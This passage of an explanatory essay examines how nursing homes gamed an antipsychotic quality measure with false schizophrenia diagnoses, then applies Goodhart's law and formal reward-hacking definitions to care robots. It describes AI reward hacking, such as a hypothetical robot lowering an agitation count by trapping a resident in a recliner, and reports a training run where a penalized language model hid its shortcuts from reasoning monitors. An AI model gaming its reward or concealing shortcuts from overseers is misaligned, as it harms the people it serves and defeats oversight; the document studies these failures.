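Two other studies point the other way. *Schizophrenia diagnosis rises among Black nursing home residents* (University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 2021) describes an analysis led by Shekinah Fashaw-Walters of 1.2 million long-stay residents from 2011 to 2015. After the campaign began, schizophrenia diagnoses rose by 1.7% among Black residents with dementia and fell by 1.7% among other residents with dementia. Tumolo, in *Schizophrenia Codes for Nursing Home Patients With Dementia Grew After Antipsychotic Reporting*, reports on a study by Cai and colleagues of nearly three million residents with dementia. Between 2011 and 2017, the share with a schizophrenia diagnosis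 rose by 1.9 percentage points among White residents, and the rise was 1.3 points larger among Black residents. The racial difference also appeared within individual homes, so the tendency of Black and White residents to live in different homes does not fully explain it.

The studies counted different people, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Shireman and colleagues mostly studied new arrivals and followed some groups for two years, so they could have missed a diagnosis that staff added in a resident's fourth year. Cai and colleagues counted everyone with a diagnosis, so their figure would also rise if more people with lifelong schizophrenia moved into nursing homes. Their data began in 2011, shortly before the campaign, and so provide little evidence of the earlier trend. Cai and colleagues' findings also differ from the Minnesota team's for residents who are not Black.

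Shireman's design is the best of the three for judging whether the policies raised diagnoses across the country. It is weaker evidence about a minority of homes or about Black residents, because a national average can stay flat while diagnoses change in some groups. The Minnesota result is therefore especially concerning, although Fashaw-Walters said further research was needed to determine whether the diagnoses were appropriate.

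Whichever study is right, false diagnoses cannot explain most of the national fall from 23.9% to 14.2%. If homes had exempted an extra 3.2% of all residents, the full rise that Cai and colleagues found among Black residents, and every one of them had taken an antipsychotic, the national figure would have fallen only to 21.4%. With the rise of 0.7 points in Shireman's study, it would have fallen only to 23.4%.

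### What inspectors found in 40 homes

False diagnoses can improve a single home's figure far more than the national average suggests. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes a home whose figure fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. The home's director of nursing explained that residents with the diagnosis did not count against it, and another director told inspectors that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures".

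Some homes added schizophrenia diagnoses routinely. Software alerted nurses when a resident was on an antipsychotic but had no schizophrenia diagnosis, or staff printed lists of names for clinicians. One nurse practitioner added the diagnosis for dozens of residents in a day after a caller said that their drugs were "triggering something". Several homes "corrected" assessments they had already submitted, telling CMS that the originals contained data-entry errors.

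Staff in two homes said company officials had told them to diagnose schizophrenia in anyone on an antipsychotic who had a condition under a "schizophrenia umbrella". The umbrella covered more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma. Some staff objected. Staff in one home said the director of nursing refused to sign off assessments until they added the diagnosis.

The false diagnoses also damaged the records that doctors, pharmacists and inspectors needed to look after residents. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and question any without an adequate reason, but a schizophrenia diagnosis counted as an adequate reason for an antipsychotic. One medical director admitted changing diagnoses so that inspectors would not cite the home. Families often did not know about the new diagnosis. Clinicians sometimes attributed symptoms to schizophrenia without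 looking for another cause, as they did with an 85-year-old woman whose symptoms more likely came from an acute change in her condition.

The companion report, HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), covers the same 40 inspections and explains why homes were giving so many antipsychotics. One woman received them for yelling at night, which her family said she did when staff were slow to answer her call light. Another became upset when staff sprayed her in the shower. She was much calmer when they poured water from a cup, but staff did not add this to her care plan. Nurses in Louisiana gave an 88-year-old an extra dose almost every night to "keep it smooth sailing", although there was no record of disruptive behaviour.

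Staff in these homes wanted quiet residents, which encouraged them to use more antipsychotics, but the homes got better star ratings for reporting less use of them. A home could keep residents quiet with the drugs and still report lower use by giving those residents a false diagnosis.

Neither report shows how common this was. HHS OIG chose the 40 inspections from those CMS carried out between 2018 and 2021, partly because they included citations for inappropriate antipsychotic use and false diagnoses. This selection is useful for learning how the practice worked, but not for estimating a national rate. The investigators also relied on the inspectors' written accounts without independently verifying them.

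Holly Harmon of the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, also said the reports covered "a very small subset of specifically selected nursing homes" and did not indicate national trends. *OIG Hits SNFs Hard on Antipsychotics Use, RN Experts Want Perspective* (Connole, 2026) adds that audits of dementia care or schizophrenia coding had affected the ratings of less than 1% of the country's 15,000 homes. That figure does not give a national rate either, because CMS audits only selected homes. Amy Stewart, a nursing executive, told Connole that medication had helped control her father's aggression, which the family feared would lead him to hurt someone.

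Some wrong diagnoses may not be fraudulent. In AAPACN's *How the DNS Can Lead Risk Mitigation for Schizophrenia Diagnoses*, the nursing director Amber Givens describes an overwhelmed physician who asks a nurse for an opinion. The nurse, who is monitoring the home's rate of antipsychotic use, suggests schizophrenia, and the physician agrees. Often neither fully understands the diagnostic criteria, so punishing fraud would do little to prevent such cases.

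### The 2026 repair

CMS began to respond before the reports came out. Since early 2023 it has audited selected homes' schizophrenia records and adjusted the ratings of those that fail. It was due to change the measure itself on 28 January 2026, three months later than first planned.

| | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of antipsychotic use | The home's assessment, covering seven days | The assessment plus claims for prescriptions filled at any time in the quarter |
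| Evidence of an exempting diagnosis | The home's assessment | The assessment, with support from claims |
| Residents in hospice care | Included | Left out |
| National figure | 14.64% | 16.98% expected |

The national figures come from CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). The rate rose by 2.34 points because the new method counts more of the existing drug use, not because residents started taking more drugs.

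If the old measure was perfectly accurate in 2011 and all its errors came later, antipsychotic use fell from 23.9% to the new figure of 16.98%, a drop of 29% rather than the published 40.6%. The real fall was probably larger than 29%, since the old measure must have missed some use in 2011 too and the new one covers a whole quarter. False diagnoses that also appear in claims would make the real fall smaller. Most of the published fall probably reflects fewer residents taking antipsychotics, though some of them may have moved to other sedating drugs.

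CMS sorts homes into ten equal groups by their figures, so a home's star rating depends on how it compares with others. A higher national figure therefore does not by itself lower every home's rating. Homes that reported honestly should rise relative to those whose hidden use now counts.

The revised calculation also had errors. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* explains that CMS soon found it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and planned a correction for 29 April 2026. CMS then found that incomplete hospice data had led it to include residents it should have excluded. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* reports that this affected about 2% of residents in the measure for the first quarter of 2026. CMS expected little effect on ratings and scheduled that correction for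 28 October.

Because of how it is designed, the measure can also count residents who never take an antipsychotic. In an article for the trade magazine Provider, the nurse Jessie McGill describes a resident who comes back from hospital with a new antipsychotic prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, the resident counts for the whole quarter. Homes now have a reason to review hospital prescriptions quickly, which could benefit residents, but the measure can also penalise a home that did so.

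### Data the home does not control

The new measure is harder to manipulate because a home can no longer remove a resident from it just by editing an assessment. Outside data, such as the hospice records, also contain errors, but gaps in a federal database do not systematically favour the homes that most want a better rating.

Claims are only partly independent of the home, though, because a doctor who works with the home may supply the diagnosis. In some of the 40 inspections, the medical director had made the false diagnosis. McGill advises homes to have clinicians review antipsychotics and the related diagnoses during visits so that both appear on the claim. This is good record-keeping for residents who really have schizophrenia, but the same visit could also give a false diagnosis the supporting claim it now needs.

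The repair also does nothing about substitution, because the measure still counts only antipsychotics. To detect homes switching residents to other sedating drugs, CMS would have to publish figures on the use of those drugs too. To detect some of the other ways to game the measure, HHS OIG recommends looking for homes with many new schizophrenia diagnoses or frequent corrections to past assessments, and for similar patterns across homes with the same owner. It lists all three of the report's recommendations as not yet implemented.

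Many in the industry want a different change. Project PAUSE, a coalition of national organisations, urged the health secretary to drop the measure from the star ratings, calling it "wholly ineffective" and an obstacle to individual care. The American Society of Consultant Pharmacists (ASCP, 2026) blamed the measure for the false diagnoses and asked for one that separates appropriate from inappropriate use. They have a point, since the measure exempts only three diagnoses, so a resident who takes brexpiprazole for agitation in Alzheimer's dementia, an FDA-approved use, still counts against the home.

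CMS is reconsidering its policy on antipsychotics in nursing homes after lobbying by groups with backing from antipsychotic manufacturers. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration weighs looser policies on nursing home antipsychotic use*, the agency wants to support clinically justified use while still discouraging inappropriate prescribing. Rowland (2026) reports that one option is to let homes stop reporting antipsychotics when they can show that the use was appropriate. If homes could show this with their own notes, staff would have a reason to record the use as appropriate, just as they once had a reason to record schizophrenia. An outside clinician who examined the resident would be a better judge but would cost more.

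A care robot that logs its own successes would be much like a home that completes its own assessments. Pharmacy bills would be little help in checking the robot's log, because they can show whether a resident received a drug but not whether she had a good afternoon. In the 40 homes, the clearest evidence came from people who knew the residents. One psychiatrist, who had known a man since before he moved into the home, heard about his new diagnosis and asked, "Where did you see that diagnosis?"

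## How optimizing a measure separates it from the person's good

Some US nursing homes improved their ratings by falsifying diagnoses, but even when nobody cheats, a measure can improve without wellbeing improving. A care robot with accurate sensors and a simple instruction to reduce agitation can choose the available response that is worst for the person.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary management in the UK, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have discovered the problem first. Campbell's version was that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular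 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That wording doesn't explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful to a designer because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Selecting for luck

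Suppose a robot tries 20 activities, one each evening, and keeps the one that left the resident calmest. That activity is probably good for her, but luck probably also contributed to the result. Perhaps the corridor was quiet, or her daughter had visited that afternoon. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal.

To see how much of the winning score is luck, suppose each activity's score is its true benefit plus a random error, where benefit and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Real benefit then accounts for half the variance in scores, so an activity's expected benefit is half its score. An activity that scores 2 has an expected benefit of 1, and reporting its score as its benefit would overstate the benefit by a factor of two on average.

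Averaging the test over four evenings cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so the share becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a score of 2 implies an expected benefit of 1.6. If some activities are tested more often than others, a robot that picks the highest score can choose an activity with a lower expected benefit. For example, an activity that scored 2 on a single evening has an expected benefit of 1, while one that averaged 1.5 over four evenings has an expected benefit of 1.2.

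This mechanism affects every inexact measure, but the effect is usually mild. With errors like these, the top-scoring activity is still a better choice than one picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when optimizing the measure further is useless and "strong" when it does harm.

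If a resident takes off a motion-sensing wristband and leaves it on the table, it records perfect stillness, which the robot counts as calm. The calmest few of several hundred evenings might all be ones when she wasn't wearing it. If she takes it off at random, those evenings provide no information about which activities suit her. But if she takes it off when an activity upsets her, the robot will learn to favour the activities that upset her.

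### Leaving the range where the measure worked

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure leads to situations unlike those in which people observed its link to the goal. In this invented example, a resident keeps getting up from her chair. The agitation count is the number of episodes sensors register in one afternoon. The last column, which a real designer would not have, gives the afternoon's true value for her, from 0 to 10.

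| Response | Agitation count | True good |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore her | 12 | 3 |
| Accompany her | 6 | 8 |
| Play music | 5 | 6 |
| Talk her back to her chair | 3 | 3 |
| Seat her in a recliner she cannot leave | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the staff use only the first three responses, equally often. Afternoons with fewer episodes then tend to be better, and the correlation between a low count and the true good is 0.86. A robot that has the same three options and minimizes the count will play music. Accompanying her would be better, but music still makes her afternoon twice as good as ignoring her would.

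If the robot can choose from all five options, it picks the recliner. Her afternoon is then worth 1, which is worse than if the robot had ignored her. The robot is still using the same count, and the sensors are working properly.

The designer could not have found this out by studying the staff's afternoons more carefully. A straight line fitted to the first three responses predicts a true good of about 9.5 for a count of 1. Recording another thousand afternoons of the same three responses would make that prediction more precise but would not correct it. Across all five responses, the correlation between a low count and the true good is −0.23.

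Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An agitation count has a similar limit. Once a person cannot get up, the fact that she doesn't is no evidence of whether she wants to.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply, often with little or no warning. In the example, the fall from 6 to 1 could follow a software update that lets the robot operate a motorized recliner, even if its record had been good until then.

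### Acting on the sign and not its cause

Suppose a man has a toothache that makes him miserable and makes him shout, and a microphone counts the shouts. Intervening at any of several points between the toothache and the count would lower the count.

A dentist can remove the cause of both the man's misery and his shouting by treating the tooth. A sedative breaks the link between the two by leaving him in pain but too drowsy to call out. A robot could also lower the count without reducing the shouting, by playing music loud enough to mask his voice or by parking where its microphone cannot pick him up. Manheim and Garrabrant call such failures causal Goodhart, because the intervention changes the relationship that made the measure informative.

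Even the dentist's visit changes what the count of shouts measures. Most of his shouts were signs of pain before the visit, whereas afterwards he may shout mainly to greet a friend across the lounge. The first reduction in the count was good for him, but a robot that kept reducing it would discourage him from talking to his friend.

The recliner fails in this way too, since it stops the woman from getting up without addressing her reason for doing so. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together. A designer can look for this one before training by checking whether each of the robot's possible actions would lower the count for someone who was still unhappy. The recliner would, because it lowers the count for anybody. Accompanying the woman would generally lower it only if she was getting up out of boredom or loneliness, and in that case it would help her.

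### Being gamed by another party

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as the homes did when they added false schizophrenia diagnoses. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the "cobra effect", after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) tells a similar story about French-colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off rats' tails to collect a bounty, then released the rats to breed.

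A robot programme gives several people an opportunity to distort the measure. If a home pays its supplier according to how far agitation falls, the supplier can raise the threshold at which the sensors register an episode. If managers judge a care worker by the same measure, she can take noisy residents to their rooms, out of the sensors' reach. The robot would then learn from false data, even though nobody had changed how it was trained.

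*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that selecting on noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is reasonable, because in the simple case noise exaggerates a real benefit, whereas Goodhart described a relationship that collapses. The first matters in practice because "adversarial" can cover both a dishonest supplier and a robot that merely follows its score. Manheim suggests secrecy as one defence against gaming, and a home could hide from its supplier which afternoons it will check. But nobody can keep the reward itself out of training, because training works by scoring what the robot does.

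### Two definitions of reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a system does well on the reward it receives but badly on what its designers wanted. They define this precisely by comparing policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. S is the stand-in reward that the robot receives, which technical papers call a "proxy" reward. R is the true reward, which here is the person's good. J(π, S) and J(π, R) are the average amounts of S and R that a policy π earns.

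Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. S and R are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J(π, S) < J(π′, S) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" defines a reward as hackable if at least one change of policy raises the score and makes the real outcome worse. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, so the reward is hackable. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the score and make the outcome worse. The paper's rule of thumb is that a designer can leave things out as long as all the omissions together matter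 no more than any single thing the reward includes. An agitation count leaves out pleasure, company and choice, which together surely matter more than one bout of pacing.

By this definition, the count in the five-response example is hackable even if only the first three responses are available, because switching from accompanying the woman to playing music lowers the count from 6 to 5 and her good from 8 to 6.

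The definition is very hard to satisfy once a robot can also choose at random between responses. If accompanying her led to a count of 4 instead of 6, the count would rank the first three responses correctly. But if a robot accompanied her on 70% of afternoons and ignored her on the rest, its average count would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, and her average good would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. Always playing music gives a better count, 5, but a worse life, 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is possible, a reward can avoid all reversals only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A robot can't learn anything from a constant reward.

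Skalse and colleagues' definition, which they describe as conservative, rules out almost every usable reward, so it cannot help anyone choose between rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers pick a measure. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose something that correlates with good results there. The paper's definition therefore refers to a base policy, π_base, such as what staff do now.

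Laidlaw and colleagues first require S to be a reasonable measure, meaning that it has a positive correlation r with R across the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

r = E[ (S − J(π_base, S)) ÷ σ_S × (R − J(π_base, R)) ÷ σ_R ] > 0.

Here E is the average under the base policy, and σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Reward hacking has then occurred if optimizing S produces a policy π that is worse in truth than the base policy:

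J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test for the policy that maximizes S and notes that this version is less strict than the earlier definition.

In the example, S is the agitation count with a minus sign, so fewer episodes give a higher score. The base policy is the staff's equal mix of ignoring her, accompanying her and playing music. The correlation r is 0.86, so the count qualifies as a reasonable measure. Her average good under this policy is (3 + 8 + 6) ÷ 3, or about 5.7.

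| Robot's options | Response it chooses | Her good | Staff's average | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | Music | 6 | 5.7 | No |
| All five | Recliner | 1 | 5.7 | Yes |

Whether this qualifies as hacking depends on the base policy. If the staff already used all five responses equally often, r would be −0.23, and the count would fail the first requirement. Under the definition, it would then be a bad measure from the start rather than a good one that the robot had hacked. That home could at least detect the problem from its own afternoons, if it had some other way to judge how they went.

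### A penalty that fell on the report

Signs of distress can bring help. A woman who rattles a locked door may get someone to open it. If a robot loses points whenever she shouts, it is penalized for her reporting a problem as well as for the problem itself. In an accident at Google, a similar penalty affected a language model.

Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly, and it may mention the shortcut in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

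Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement, even though the number of silent shortcuts had about quadrupled.

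This was one small run, not part of a production model. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the mentions to stop. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise.

Suppose the same shift happened to a resident who is distressed 100 times every month. If she showed it 89 times in the first month and 64 times in a later one, a count of visible distress would fall by 28% although she was distressed just as often.

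The analogy has limits. Google's penalty changed the model that wrote the reasoning, whereas a care robot's penalty changes the robot and affects the resident only through what the robot does. She might stop calling because no one ever comes, but dementia may limit how much she learns from that. The robot could also silence her without her learning anything, for instance by distracting her each time she begins to speak. She is also the person the system is supposed to help, and she is not taking shortcuts or concealing a fault.

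The problem is worse in care because distress that a resident never shows may leave no trace, whereas Google could count the model's silent shortcuts by inspecting its solutions. A home that wants to keep learning from a resident's shouts therefore has a reason to use them to call a person to her side and to keep them out of the robot's reward.

### Is a rough measure, used mildly, better than none?

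A designer might accept all this but reply that every measure is imperfect, that the robot needs some signal, and that following a count only loosely should still do more good than having no count.

The example partly supports this. With ordinary options, minimizing the count gave the woman a better afternoon than ignoring her. She does even better under a milder rule, where the robot picks at random among responses that keep the count at 6 or below. With the first three options, it accompanies her half the time and plays music the other half, for an average good of 7, compared with 6 under strict minimization.

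*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues the opposite, that optimizing a measure "however weakly" makes people more likely to miss their target. This is too strong as a general claim, because choosing the higher score is better than ignoring the scores when the only problem is well-behaved noise. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

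But mild optimization protects her less when the robot has bad options. With all five responses available, keeping the count at 6 or below gives an average good of (8 + 6 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4.5. That is far better than the recliner every day and better than ignoring her, but worse than the 5.7 she gets from the staff. It also puts her in the recliner on a quarter of her afternoons. Comparing the rule with "no measure" is misleading here, because without the count the staff would use their own judgement.

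The designer also needs to know how mild the optimization must be, which the score doesn't show. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, the stand-in and true rewards first rose together, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the stand-in kept rising. A designer watching only the agitation count would see steady progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an error that looks small on tested cases may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds. So a small error in testing is reassuring only if someone has shown that it stays small for everything the robot can do.

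Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more exact version of mildness. They subtract from the stand-in reward a penalty that grows as the robot's behaviour departs from the base policy, and they prove that this can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation between the two rewards is weaker. They tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in training language models from human feedback. In each case, the stand-in reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty made the true outcome worse than the base policy's. Adding the penalty improved the true outcome.

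Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence as a penalty because it discourages rare responses much more strongly than the KL divergence, the usual penalty in language-model training. Suppose staff use the recliner on one afternoon in 100 and divide the rest equally among the first three responses. If a robot always chooses a response that staff use with probability p, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1/p, which is 1.1 for music and 4.6 for the recliner. The chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, which is about 2 for music and 99 for the recliner.

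They would compare the situations the robot brings about as well as its actions. Pressing the recliner's button is one action among hundreds in an afternoon, so it might barely affect a comparison of actions alone, but the four hours she spent unable to get up would show clearly in a comparison of situations.

This is the strongest argument for using a rough measure, but it has two weaknesses in dementia care. The size of the penalty depends on how closely the count correlates with the person's good, which nobody can observe directly. The guarantee is also relative to current practice, so if staff already keep residents in recliners most afternoons, a robot that stays close to what staff do will keep residents there too.

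Optimizing mildly cannot help if the people who chose the measure wanted different things from it. Manheim argues that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric. A care home may want an agitation count to fall so that residents are happier and so that two care workers can manage a shift meant for three. When the woman wants to walk to the door and nobody is free to go with her, those aims conflict, and a lower count would satisfy only the staffing aim.

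## Writing a care robot's reward: two published examples worked through

To train a care robot, someone has to decide how many points to subtract for an angry outburst and how many to add for a finished task. Two teams have published these numbers in enough detail to work out what their robots are rewarded for. So far, both teams have tested their robots only on simulated patients.

Both teams had good aims. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot meant to support people's independence by giving them as little help as possible with a shopping task. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one meant to encourage people to talk about their memories while keeping them in a good mood.

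At each step, both robots classify the person's condition (the state), pick one of a few kinds of thing to say (the action) and receive points for the result. The shopping robot records only whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. These four yes-or-no answers give 16 possible states, so its whole policy, with one action for each state, fits in a small table.

The robots fill in that table by a method called Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

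Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.05 × [r + 0.95 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next. If the old estimate was 100 and the latest step gives 120, the new estimate is 101. The discount factor, 0.95, makes a point on the next step worth slightly less than a point now. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, which can reveal a better action.

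### COACH, an earlier assistant for handwashing

COACH, a system developed by researchers in Toronto, watches a person with dementia at a washbasin through a camera and plays a recorded prompt when the person gets stuck. In a version that Boger, Hoey and colleagues published in 2006, the system received 300 points when the person finished washing their hands and 3 points the first time they reached each step. Each prompt subtracted 3, 5 or 7 points, depending on how detailed it was, and the reward did not include the person's mood.

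The designers rewarded each step only the first time it was completed, because otherwise the system could have gained by guiding someone through the same step repeatedly. They also warned that if the penalty for calling the caregiver was larger than the reward for finishing the task, the system could do better by waiting forever. They adjusted the numbers until the system's behaviour looked right in simulated trials.

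COACH calculated its policy from a model of how people respond to prompts, rather than learning by trial and error. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues point out that researchers can build such a model from data but cannot get the rewards that way. The team hoped to improve the rewards by showing the resulting behaviour to caregivers, who often find it hard to put a number on a prompt but can recognise good prompting.

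Unlike the two newer robots, COACH was later tested with real people. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports an eight-week trial of a later version with six residents of a care facility. The five with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver's help, compared with 4.4 when COACH was off, and needed a caregiver's input 0.6 times per wash instead of 1.7. Five people are too few to show how well COACH would work for others, but performance fell when the researchers removed the system and recovered when they brought it back.

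In the trial, COACH also gave more prompts that people did not need (152) than prompts that they did (147). Most of the mistaken prompts told people to use the soap, often when they had finished washing and were drying their hands. Three participants answered that they had already done the step. One woman often asked what she had done, then told the device to "Shut up". Another often replied to the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH had no speech recognition, so it could not take any of these answers into account.

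### How to simulate a patient

Yuan and colleagues trained their robot on 180,000 simulated shopping trips (6,000 rounds of 30), using a table of probabilities to simulate the person. For example, at each step, a shopper who has no difficulties and gets no help has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful, 30% of becoming confused, 5% of becoming angry and 20% of disengaging. Once a difficulty appears, it almost never goes away without help.

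The language model GPT-4o then turns the result into a description of the shopper's behavior. If the table's result is that the shopper is disengaged, GPT-4o describes someone who looks away and trails off in mid-sentence. A second copy reads the description and guesses the state, and a third turns the robot's chosen action into a spoken sentence. The dialogue can look realistic even if the probabilities are wrong, because the language model only puts the table's result into words.

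Yuan and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, drawing on qualitative observations of people with dementia. They also judged the dialogues themselves. They acknowledge that a higher score in simulation does not necessarily mean better care.

Zhao and colleagues used a simulator from *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They call its probabilities "empirical", but the 2021 paper says that the probabilities came from earlier qualitative studies and that a model based on real data was the next step.

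To speed up learning, Zhao and colleagues also had software work out which of the robot's actions cause which changes in the patient. Two dementia nurse practitioners found the resulting diagram plausible. But the software had analysed simulated sessions, so at best it could recover the assumptions already in the simulator.

### A hint for someone who is doing well

The shopping robot can do nothing, encourage ("Keep at it"), give a hint ("Is there anything missing?") or give an instruction ("Check the recipe again"). A trip consists of subtasks, such as finding one item on the list. The robot gets these points:

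| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Person is angry | −5 per step |
| Person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 per step for each |
| Another attempt, another time step | −1 for each |
| Subtask finished | +50 |
| Help on the step that finishes the subtask | −1 for encouragement, −3 for a hint, −5 for an instruction |
| Subtask skipped after five failed attempts | −10 |
| Whole task finished | +20 |

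The penalties for helping are meant to make the robot hold back, but the best policy that Yuan and colleagues found still gives a hint even when the simulated shopper has no difficulties.

This follows from the paper's probabilities. A subtask counts as finished when the shopper has started it and has none of the four difficulties. Without help, the chance of that on the next step is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.37. In the simulator, a hint prevents all new forgetfulness and confusion, which raises the chance to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Encouragement prevents anger and disengagement instead. The next table shows each chance multiplied by the points for finishing. Its last column gives the average total Yuan and colleagues obtained when they ran the policies that take each action in this state.

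| Action when all is well | Chance of finishing on the next step | Points for finishing | Expected points | Average total in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.37 | 50 | 18.6 | – |
| Encourage | 0.49 | 49 | 24.0 | 133.5 |
| Hint | 0.76 | 47 | 35.7 | 144.3 |
| Instruct | 0.76 | 45 | 34.2 | 139.2 |

Unlike the robot's full calculation, the expected points cover only the next step and leave out the smaller penalties, but they rank the three kinds of help in the same order as the full simulations did.

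A 3-point penalty is far too small to matter against a reward of 50. The penalty for a hint would have to exceed 25 points before doing nothing became the better choice. The penalty also applies only when the subtask is finished, so a failed hint loses no more points than staying silent for the same step.

Encouraging the shopper earns this robot more reward than doing nothing, however good the shopper's memory is. Suppose m is the chance that the shopper neither forgets nor gets confused on the next step. Doing nothing is then worth 50 × 0.76 × m, or 38m, while encouragement is worth 49m. Encouragement is worth more whenever m is above zero because, in the simulator, it always prevents anger and disengagement. The penalty for encouragement would have to be more than 12 points, instead of 1, for doing nothing to be better.

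The hints may help the simulated shopper, who is more likely than not to run into trouble on the next step. A real shopper might be steadier, or might find a question after every item irritating. The simulator cannot capture that irritation, because hints never make its shoppers angry. Whether shopping alone is worth a few more mistakes depends on the shopper, but the reward fixes that trade-off at 3 points for everyone.

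### "I already did it!"

In one published dialogue, the simulated shopper snaps, "I already did it!" and calls the whole thing annoying. The robot replies that the shopper is doing great and that it understands the frustration, then steers the conversation away from the anger. Yuan and colleagues present this as an empathetic response.

The robot does not check whether the shopper's complaint is justified. None of the 16 states records what is in the basket, so the reward is the same either way. In the COACH trial, three people correctly said much the same thing after mistaken prompts.

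The robot soothes the shopper with encouragement because that is the only help that works on anger in the simulator. Encouragement ends anger 95% of the time, while hints and instructions have no effect on it. The robot has no action for apologising or looking in the basket.

Soothing also earns the robot a high reward. An angry shopper cannot finish a subtask, because finishing requires all four difficulties to be absent. If anger is the only difficulty and the robot encourages the shopper, the chance that every difficulty is absent on the next step is 0.95 × 0.63 × 0.62, or 0.37. The last two figures reflect the simulator's assumption that anger makes forgetting and confusion more likely. Encouraging the shopper is therefore worth 0.37 × 49, or about 18 points on average, while any other response has no chance of earning the 50 points.

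In the simulation, calming down and finishing the subtask are the same event, because GPT-4o is instructed to complete the task whenever the shopper has no difficulties. A real person could calm down with the wrong tin in the basket, or stop arguing because there was no point. If a designer used the same rule with real people, the robot would collect its 50 points in both cases.

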